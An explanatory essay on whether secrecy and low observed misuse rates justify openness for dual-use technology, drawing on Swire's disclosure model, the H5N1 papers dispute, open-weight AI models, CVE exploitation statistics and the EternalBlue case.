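# Security through obscurity and low rates of malicious use in dual-use technology: when the argument holds and how it fails

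## The two arguments and the terms they use

Dual-use technology is knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm. It includes software that probes networks for weaknesses, laboratory methods for altering microbes, many industrial chemicals, and AI models that answer technical questions. Trump (2020) writes in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* that all technology has dual-use aspects, and gives the internet as an example. If the term applies that widely, calling a technology dual-use doesn't settle whether to publish, sell or restrict it. Disputes over those choices are about how much harm is likely to result and who is likely to cause it.

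People often make two arguments for leaving a dual-use technology open, or for protecting it only by making it hard to find and use. The obscurity argument is that the danger stays contained because few people know how to cause harm with the technology. The low-rate argument is that the danger is small because few people have tried. People often combine the two, as in "it has been available for years and nothing happened", but they rest on different facts and either can fail without the other.

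### Obscurity and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security through obscurity is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how something works or where its weaknesses lie. Computer security specialists usually use the phrase as a criticism. Gene Spafford, who helped to spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990, later thought that people had taken it too far. His 2008 post *Security Through Obscurity*, written for CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, points out that one aim of security is to increase the effort an attacker must spend, which secrecy does. An attacker who has to probe a system to understand it may also be detected. Spafford added that most systems in use already rely on obscurity, and that it works because a flaw does no damage until someone hostile finds it.

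He objected to secrecy as the main protection because it is brittle. Disclosure, which means making a weakness, method or design known to others, either publicly or within a limited group, can remove nearly all of that protection at once. An attacker who finds the secret and tells no one can keep exploiting it while the owners still believe they are safe.

The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short, changeable secret that the correspondents share. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws a wider rule from it, that designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace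 because each one is a point where the system can fail. The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the design, but it does not require them to publish it.

Ed Felten's *Security by Obscurity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a method. First, people can change keys and use different ones in different places, so the loss of one does only local damage, whereas methods are hard to vary. Second, the difficulty of guessing a random key can be calculated, since a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, but nobody can calculate the odds that an opponent will work out a method.

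Felten was responding to Peter Swire's model of when disclosure helps security, and he granted that some secrets have no key. A navy that must get a troopship across an ocean can only hide the route. Dangerous knowledge in biology or chemistry is more like the route than the key. The added difficulty is that a published method may stay usable for decades, while a route stops mattering once the ship has docked. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that biological information is increasingly the main security concern, more than biological material, and that existing practice handles it poorly.

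### How the arguments come apart

Almost every driver knows how to run down a pedestrian on purpose, but almost none does it because people do not want to. Conversely, suppose that only twenty people know of a flaw in a common lock, but fifteen of them are burglars. Break-ins are then frequent even though very few people know of the flaw.

The arguments also fail for different reasons. A single publication, or a tool that does the difficult part, can quickly end obscurity. Unwillingness is probably more durable, but it is less reassuring as more people become able to cause harm. If one person in a million were willing to misuse a technology, a small town would probably have no such person, but the world would have about 8,000.

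Bioterrorism shows how hard it is to tell whether attacks are rare because few people want to commit them or because few people can. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, the researcher David Manheim suggested first asking why there is so little terrorism of any sort, and answered that most people do not want to do it and are busy with other things. The article adds that the few who are motivated rarely have the necessary expertise. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead attributes the rarity of attacks mostly to technological limits. Its author believes that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

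A better tool will attract few malicious users if attacks are rare because few people want to commit them, but many if attacks are rare because few people have the skill. Both explanations fit the small number of past attacks, so those attacks cannot show which one is correct.

### Expected harm and the base rate

A simple identity keeps the arguments apart:

**expected harm per year = number of capable people × share who try × chance of success × harm per success**

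Capable people are those who could carry out the harmful act with the knowledge and tools they have. The share who try is the fraction of capable people who make an attempt in a given year, counting one attempt per person. The chance of success is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and harm per success is the average harm across successful attempts. These definitions make the equation true, so people can disagree only about the values of its terms.

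Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a six-term version to turn tests of AI models into estimates of risk. The terms are the number of people of a given type, the share who are able to carry out an attack, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti estimates the early terms separately for people with different levels of scientific training, because the few experts and the large untrained public differ in ability and perhaps in willingness, and a single average would not describe either group accurately. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a related chain to ask whether many poorly equipped actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk.

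The obscurity argument is about the number of capable people and partly about the chance of success, since people who half understand a method fail more often. The low-rate argument is about the number of attempts, which is the number of capable people multiplied by the share who try. Neither argument is about harm per success.

A base rate of misuse is the number of harmful uses divided by a stated total, such as all users, all uses or all years observed, and the figure has no meaning without that total. In an invented example, ten million people each use a tool 100 times a year, and one use in a million is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious uses out of a billion each year. If a different person is behind each of those, one user in ten thousand is an abuser. The rate per use makes the tool look almost free of misuse, even though somebody abuses it nearly three times a day.

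Now let half of the attempts succeed, which gives 500 successes a year, and vary only the harm that each one does.

| Harm per success | Expected harm per year | Expected harm per use of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| $200 every time | $100,000 | one hundredth of a cent |
| $200 million every time | $100 billion | $100 |
| $200 in 499 cases, $100 billion in one | about $100 billion | about $100 |

The rate of misuse is one in a million in every row. In the top row, hardly any safeguard would be justified, while in the others the tool would have to be very valuable to be worth having. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A base rate measures only the probability.

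The bottom row shows tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from very rare, very large events. The typical misuse in that row costs $200, and an investigator who sampled a few dozen cases would probably conclude that the problem was minor. If the $100 billion case happened on average once a century instead of once a year, expected harm would still be about $1 billion a year, and most decades would pass without such a case.

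### "It has been available for years and nothing happened"

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions in which Swiss life scientists clearly stated the combined argument. Most of the 46 participants rated the risk of misuse of biological material as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. They reasoned that many molecular and biotechnological tools had been around for years, yet research-related misuse on a large scale had occurred only once, in the anthrax letters of 2001. They also thought it highly unlikely that criminals or terrorists would use cutting-edge techniques, though some worried about secret state programmes.

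The equipment for a technology may be on sale and the method published, yet only people with years of laboratory experience may be able to make the method work. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. If the need for tacit knowledge has kept attacks rare, the technology was never available in the sense required for the argument from low rates of malicious use, and the low rate reflects obscurity.

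In one hypothetical world, 100 people are capable of some attack, and one in a thousand of them tries in a given year. In another, a million people are capable, and one in ten million tries. Both worlds see an attempt about once a decade, so counting past attempts can't distinguish them. If a new tool then makes a million people capable in each world, the second still sees about one attempt a decade, because a million people there were already capable. The first sees about a thousand attempts a year if the newly capable people are as willing to try as the original 100. They may well be less or more willing, but the earlier record can't be used to check this because it was compiled before they were capable.

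Uplift is how much such a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers measure it by giving one group the tool and comparing its results with those of a baseline group, such as people with only ordinary internet access. Large uplift can change two terms of the identity at once, because it improves the odds for people who were already capable and makes others capable.

Scott Alexander made a more careful version of the combined argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. The average could still be very high, as the bottom row of the table illustrates, and Alexander does not rest his case on the median. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as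 effective, so a small attack would alarm governments in time for them to act. He also raises the best objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier. If he is wrong, the low rate of attacks that made the technology look safe would also leave governments without a warning.

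Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reply to the combined argument more bluntly in *Beyond the Binary*, writing that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, this is too strong, because years without a catastrophe are evidence against the most alarming estimates. The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record and on whether conditions have stayed the same.

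### Open-weight and closed models

For AI models, whether conditions stay the same depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It may not be fully open source, because developers often withhold the training data or code, as Özcan and colleagues explain. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can log and block their use.

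The difference between closed and open-weight models affects both how well misuse can be prevented and how well it can be counted. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the closed model Claude, found people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody keeps comparable records of use for a model that runs on its users' own computers. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A low count of misuse for an open-weight model may therefore mean either that little misuse occurred or that nobody could see it.

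Defenders of open weights often appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. In a July 2026 post, the programmer antirez called open-weight models the mildest of the dangers from AI, partly because developers release them after similarly capable models have been available as a service for some time. This is the "it has been available for years" argument on a shorter timescale, but "available" covers two different kinds of access. The provider of a hosted model can log and block its use, which it can't do when people run downloaded weights on their own computers. A year with little misuse of closed models is therefore only partial evidence about what will happen when equivalent weights are public.

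A low observed rate of misuse does not by itself justify openness or weak protection. The rate covers only the attempts that someone noticed, by people who were capable at the time. A decision to publish also depends on who will be capable after publication, how many of them will attempt misuse, and how much harm the worst successful attempt could do.

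## When keeping a secret protects people

Computer security specialists warn that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies warn that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message announcing his article to a mailing list of security researchers, Peter Swire (2004) called both sayings clichés that are often wrong. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, wanted to explain how disclosure could improve security in one setting and damage it in another.

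### Swire's model

Disclosure can help attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. It can also help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness, or by alerting more of them to it. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* rates each effect high or low, which gives four cases. The table uses his names for the cases and adds an example of each.

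| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: where an army has buried its mines | Information sharing: details of a fraud that is spreading between banks |
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: program code that many outsiders check |

An army has little to learn from strangers about its own minefield. It knows who its soldiers are, can tell them privately where the mines are, and can order them to change the defences. The maker of a popular program doesn't know its millions of users and can't tell them about a flaw without also telling hackers, and nobody can order the users to install a fix. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most in conditions like the software maker's.

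The better a secret protects people, the more its disclosure helps attackers. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the model, gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit works against a trespasser who comes once, but not against someone who has seen it or heard about it from a friend. Secrecy therefore protects best when attackers have learned nothing from earlier attacks, whether their own or other people's.

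Whether secrecy protects people depends partly on how often attackers can try. Storming a walled city was expensive and got people killed, but a hacker anywhere in the world can send thousands of probes at a firewall, the barrier around a computer network, for almost nothing. The US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote. Secrecy can still help protect some computer systems against a first attack. Swire suggested the national power grid, because small probes would not reveal how its control centres would respond to a full assault.

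He also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. Someone with one copy and one try has a 1 in 12 chance of getting in, but someone who can get more copies can try each way in turn and will succeed by the twelfth attempt.

That certainty depends on learning from failed attempts as well as on repetition. If the designer could move the traps at random after every attempt, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts would succeed would be only about 65%, and a failure would not help the attacker choose the next try. Swire recommended changing defences often and unpredictably for this reason. Giving each user a separate encryption key has a similar effect.

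Hidden surveillance is the defense that attackers learn least about, because a burglar may never discover the camera. During the First World War, British codebreakers read a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain made the leak seem to come from inside the Mexican government, and so kept its ability to read German messages. Swire thought the security case for openness was much weaker for surveillance than for firewalls or packaged software.

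How well a secret protects people also depends on whether attackers share what they learn. Suppose a hundred people each get one try at the program with eleven traps. If they never talk to each other, about eight get in. If each reports the result to the others, at most eleven fail, so at least 89 get in. Swire compared this with video games, where one player finds a way past an obstacle and everybody can soon read about it on websites.

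Knowledge of an attack often spreads slowly. Experts told Swire that many attackers follow a script written by somebody else and get stuck if one step goes wrong. He inferred that it can make sense to delay announcing a flaw until a repair is ready. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study comparing full with limited disclosure of software flaws, found that full disclosure led to faster and more widespread attacks. Publishing flaws therefore does some harm even in software, where the slogan against obscurity is most popular.

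Disclosure may still be justified if it helps defenders more than attackers. Hackers who expose a flaw in a commercial firewall give its maker a reason to repair it quickly, and the product may improve over time. But disclosure helps defenders this way only if they can improve their defenses. Swire pointed to periods in the history of cryptography when the best codebreakers could read anything that the best codemakers wrote. Announcing a weakness in a cipher then helped more people read the messages, while the senders had no stronger cipher to switch to.

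### Replies from security specialists

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that Swire used the word "attack" for both finding flaws in a program and breaking into somebody else's computer. In a mailing-list reply headed *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) explained that researchers usually look for flaws first, in a copy of the program that they control completely. They can reset it as often as they like, so a trap that freezes the program doesn't stop them. Swire answered that some programs run only on other people's machines, and that the number of attempts was the difference he wanted to emphasise.

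Aitel's distinction also weakens one of Eugene Spafford's arguments for secrecy. Spafford had argued that an attacker who must probe a system may give himself away, but nobody will notice an attacker who practises at home.

Adam Shostack, another security specialist, liked the model but doubted that people could apply it reliably. In his 2004 blog post *Swire on Disclosure*, he focused on the variable L, how much an attacker learns from each attack. Defenders who underestimate L will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that a puzzle will take weeks to solve when it will take days. Shostack also noted that information about flaws moves through public, restricted and underground markets, and that it is hard to know how well the underground one works. Swire agreed in a comment that L is often hard to estimate. He added that if attackers can manage with incomplete information, as Shostack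 seemed to suggest, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

The model is seriously limited because defenders must guess what attackers already know, even though they can usually find out how many people use a system and how quickly those users install patches. The guess is likely to be biased, because an organisation that has kept a flaw secret wants to believe that nobody else has found it.

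Ed Felten thought Swire had slightly missed the point of the slogan. In his post for CITP, he wrote that cryptographers keep secrets too, but are careful about which ones they depend on. In practice, this means looking for a better secret before asking whether to hide a method, which is little help to a researcher whose dangerous finding has no key that could be kept secret instead.

Spafford held that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but that this protection weakens over time. In his CERIAS post, he wrote that owners who try to hide a flaw indefinitely will generally fail, especially against determined opponents. He wanted designers to build several layers of protection, so that a system could survive the discovery of a flaw until somebody fixed it. He also criticized people who publish flaws together with working attacks to force companies to act, because this often harms the public.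 Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a security textbook with Spafford, added in a comment that published code is safer only if people check it and get the flaws fixed.

### Rediscovery and repair

If secrecy only delays attackers, its value depends on how soon someone else would discover the secret and how quickly defenders could repair the weakness. Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel reached a similar conclusion in 2010 about whether governments should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the answer depends on how likely the attackers are to have the information already and whether the government can use openness to find and fix new weaknesses.

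An invented example shows how the two conditions interact. A programmer finds a flaw that will take 30 days to repair, and the repair will need another 60 days to reach nearly everyone. If the programmer publishes at once, attackers have 90 days to exploit the flaw. If the programmer tells only the software's maker and publishes when the repair is ready, attackers have 60 days. If the programmer tells nobody and a criminal finds the flaw a year later, users are safe for that year, then in danger for 90 days plus however long it takes anyone to notice the criminal. If a criminal already knows about the flaw when the programmer finds it, users who are kept in the dark are in danger from the start.

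If no repair is possible, publication starts a period of danger with no end, while secrecy delays that danger until somebody else makes the discovery. The security argument for publishing is then that it might help people invent a remedy, or at least prepare.

Rediscovery is easier to study in software than in the laboratory, because researchers can count how often different people report the same software flaw. Scientists still often defend publication by predicting that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise every laboratory could excuse publication by pointing to the others. Their rule makes sense for a journal or a funder, which can influence many laboratories, but it is less convincing for a lone scientist who knows a rival's paper will appear next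 month, since withholding would protect people for only a few weeks.

An attacker who would not have found the information independently may still be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most from a publication because they are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered its contents. The zone is wide when a discovery takes exceptional talent to make but is easy to apply, and narrow when the people who can apply it could also have made it. Publishing a scientific insight mostly helps highly capable groups, while publishing finished code helps people who could not have written it.

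### Why software is a poor guide to biology

Shevlane and Dafoe use these conditions to explain why disclosure usually works well for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and the internet delivers it to users automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw without help, because new ones constantly appear and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

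Biological findings differ from software vulnerabilities mainly because the dangers they reveal can be harder to fix. Scientists have struggled for decades to make vaccines against some viruses, including HIV, so a paper that explains how a virus could become more dangerous may not lead to any protection. Publication is easier to defend when researchers could develop a treatment in a reasonable time.

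Flaws in physical security can also be hard to fix once they are public. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Blaze acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure except giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, but the locks in millions of doors can't be updated remotely as software can.

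Knowledge about attack may also be useless for defence. In discussing whether scientists should have published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. To protect civilians, a government needs to know about blast and fallout, and it can learn about these without knowing how to make the bomb.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. When OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, its text-generating program, in 2019, critics replied that obscurity does not work and that defenders needed access. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was weak because AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting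 familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress, which could outweigh the loss.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The best-known test of these ideas in biology concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 (59%) of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the true death rate was lower because the count left out people whose infections were mild or went unnoticed. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and his colleague Kelley defended the high estimates.

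In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team and sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other and sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both teams, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish the papers. The board could only advise, because it had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

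In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why the following month in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They also thought the basic result very important, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. Publishing that result alone would warn health authorities without revealing the method. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board also worried, to a lesser degree, that laboratories trying to repeat the work might have accidents.

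In Swire's terms, this was a case for information sharing, because the details could help flu laboratories and vaccine makers as well as attackers. The board's plan therefore needed a way to get the details to the defenders alone. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed to remove them only if the government produced a written plan for giving them to responsible scientists who asked. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment, which eventually lasted about a year.

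In February 2012, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting read the full and shortened papers under tight security. They preferred full publication on public health grounds. They agreed that removing details was not workable, because nobody had a system for sending confidential information to laboratories in many countries or could set one up quickly. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details because the methods were not new.

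The board met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. By then the members had seen revised manuscripts and unpublished data on the virus in nature, and had received a classified security briefing.

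The majority found that the revised Fouchier paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority concluded from the same data that the viruses were both. The minority considered Kawaoka's results less of a problem because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought knowing the mutations could improve monitoring of viruses in birds and mammals and help governments choose strains for vaccines. They also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information, which could damage cooperation on flu. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance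 could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus in time to stop its spread.

Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board also reversed its position because it had found no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to provide one. If the board changed its mind because the papers were less dangerous than it had thought, as the majority wrote, it could still recommend removing details from a worse paper. But if the reason was that it had no way to share the details, it would face the same difficulty with a worse paper, and the stakes would be higher. All the members, including the dissenters, agreed that the world urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

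Outside the board, Fouchier's team argued that the work had defensive value. In an article excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), they wrote that how well surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs work may depend on particular mutations, so scientists need to test them against the most relevant viruses. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Holtcamp that the teams should never have done the experiments. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, doubted that national rules could contain such work, since the United States can classify only American research.

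In *Securing Medical Research*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier drew on his field's experience to argue that neither deleting technical details nor imposing export controls would work, partly because computers are not secure enough to protect the data. He did not claim to know whether these papers were dangerous, but he expected that some future research would be. His argument is strong against trying to keep a finding secret permanently, but weaker against seeking a delay of a few years, which could be valuable if scientists used the time to develop a vaccine.

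*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* later that year, after the Dutch government had insisted on an export licence. US policy then began to focus on which experiments to fund, because a finding is very hard to contain once a manuscript exists. Under a 2013 framework, the health department would fund experiments of this type only if, among other conditions, the resulting virus could also arise naturally. Epstein considers that condition the most important, because a virus that would never arise in nature threatens people only if a laboratory creates it and then fails to contain it. He criticises the 2024 policy for leaving the condition out, and notes that none of these rules cover privately funded research.

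### No known attack since 2012

More than fourteen years later, no publicly known attack has used either paper. The majority would have predicted this, but it is also compatible with most of the minority's fears. If publication had added a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still have been 87%. With an added chance of 20% a year, it would have been about 4%. The record is therefore evidence against the most alarming forecasts but provides little evidence about moderate ones. Even a 1% yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic would be a very large risk to take for the sake of publishing two papers.

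There is also no comparison case in which the journals removed the details. If they had, there would most likely still have been no attack, so the years without one are not evidence of how much difference publication made.

*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) argues that written methods rarely allow someone to repeat difficult laboratory work, which is a reason to expect few attacks even with the H5N1 papers public. It describes a project at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, in which one step failed repeatedly for two years. The published article covered those difficulties in two sentences. When two of the institute's scientists later did the step side by side with the same materials, one got 2,000 successes and the other got 20. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye concluded that fears about the H5N1 papers seemed exaggerated, and they criticised the board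 for not interviewing the people who had done the laboratory work.

Their evidence shows that tacit knowledge protects well against readers without laboratory experience. It is less reassuring about trained virologists or a state weapons programme, who may already have most of the skill and lack only the knowledge of what to try. Participants in Geneva observed that some experts could have inferred the details from the headline result. The full papers therefore helped most those people who had enough skill to use the details but not enough to infer them. Nobody knows how many such people there were or whether any wished to do harm.

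The papers will remain available, so better equipment, easier training or more capable software could still let more people use them. The 2012 decision to publish in effect covered every later year too, because the board could not reconsider it once the papers were out.

### Four kinds of secret compared

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each condition favours secrecy or disclosure for each of four secrets. The password column covers only the password itself, because the design of the login program counts as software. The pathogen column covers a finding for which no countermeasure is ready, and the site plan is for a guarded building such as a power station.

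Some of these conditions matter more than others. A fast and complete repair can justify disclosure even when disclosure helps attackers, as long as the repair comes first. Without a repair, the case for disclosure depends on whether defenders can use the information in some other way, as the majority believed they could in flu surveillance.

| Condition | Password system | Software flaw | Pathogen finding | Physical site plan |
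|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often attackers can probe | Secrecy, if the system limits guesses | Disclosure: they can test their own copy without limit | Secrecy: each attempt is slow and needs a laboratory | Secrecy: each attempt risks arrest |
| What they learn each time | Secrecy: a wrong guess rules out one password | Disclosure: they can study every failure | Mixed: skilled teams learn, but others may not know why they failed | Mixed: they learn what they see, but may miss cameras and alarms |
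| Whether they share it | Secrecy: one stolen password should open one account | Disclosure: a working attack can spread in hours | Mixed: written results travel easily, but practical skill does not | Mixed: a plan is easy to copy, but applies to one site |
| Whom disclosure helps more | Secrecy: only attackers gain | Disclosure: defenders gain more once a patch exists | Mixed: attackers may gain a method, and health agencies a warning | Secrecy: the guards already have the plan |
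| How soon others would find it | Secrecy: practically never, if it is long and random | Disclosure: often soon enough to matter | Mixed: perhaps years, but sooner if the methods are standard | Mixed: outsiders can see some of it, and staff know more |
| How fast a fix can reach everyone exposed | Secrecy: the user can replace a leaked password in minutes | Disclosure: often weeks, though some users never update | Secrecy: a vaccine may take years or never arrive | Secrecy: rebuilding is slow and expensive |
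| **Overall** | **Keep the password secret and make it easy to change** | **Tell the maker first, then publish with the patch** | **Withhold dangerous details if defenders can still get them; otherwise the choice is contested** | **Keep it secret, but do not make it the only protection** |

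## Software flaws: many are found, few are exploited, some do great damage

Software has the best public record of how often people misuse dangerous knowledge. Researchers list publicly known flaws under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, and several organisations catalogue the flaws that attackers have used against real systems. Biology has no comparable list of dangerous findings.

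Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that new CVEs in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Clubic, a French technology site, wrote that month that this was more than twice the total for 2025. It cited the security company VulnCheck, which attributed most of the surge to AI and found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of flaws.

### A steady share of a growing total

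Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number exploited grows with the total. *From 48,000 CVEs to 256 Real Threats*, a press release from the security vendor Hive Pro, gives a total of just over 48,000 flaws for 2025. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of those, and 1,400 if the total were 100,000.

The number of newly exploited flaws in the catalogues appears to be rising but has not doubled yet. VulnCheck found 884 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, according to the magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 1,000, an increase of 13%.

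Part of the gap probably exists because many of the flaws are recent. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks published and exploited flaws, counted 57,883 new CVEs in the first eight months of the year. If its count is comparable with Abdullahi's, more than 42,000 were published in the next eleven weeks, and the daily rate more than doubled. Half of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in early 2026 entered its catalogue more than 80 days after publication. Most of the autumn's flaws are newer than that, so it is too early to say what share of them attackers will exploit.

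The share of flaws that are exploited is also imprecise. Hive Pro counted 256 exploited flaws in 2025, or 0.5% of the total. VulnCheck counted 884, which would be 1.8%, but its count includes flaws published in earlier years. Zero Day Clock does not calculate a share because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new to use.

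A base rate of this kind also counts each exploited flaw once, whether criminals used it against one company or against a hundred thousand.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Former officials told them that the tool had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and that colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool.

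On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and was disguised as ransomware, but it destroyed data. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

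Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In *Wired* in 2018, Andy Greenberg put the worldwide cost of WannaCry at $4 billion to $8 billion and cited a White House estimate of more than $10 billion for NotPetya. Both figures are rough. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which let it into computers that had the patch, so EternalBlue did not cause all of its damage.

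Even so, $14 billion is a lot of damage for two attacks that shared one flaw. It is ten times the total if attackers exploited 1,400 flaws in a year and did $1 million of damage with each. Damage from software flaws seems to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events can account for most of the total. A drop in the exploited share from 1.4% to 1.3% would therefore be very weak evidence of a change in harm.

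As far as anyone knows, the NSA's secrecy worked for five years, then failed because someone stole the agency's tools. An owner who weighs only the chance that someone else will find the flaw overlooks the risk of theft. Theft is also worse than rediscovery in one respect, because a thief can take a whole collection at once. The Shadow Brokers published several tools together. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, most computers would have had the repair long before 2017, but the agency would have lost the intelligence it gathered by using the flaw.

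The case also shows that disclosure does not fully solve the problem. Microsoft learned of the flaw and released a patch before the exploit was published, which is the order that security specialists recommend. WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. Some ran Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft no longer supported and for which it released a free patch only after the attack had begun. But without the warning to Microsoft, there would have been no patch for anyone in May, and the damage would almost certainly have been much greater.

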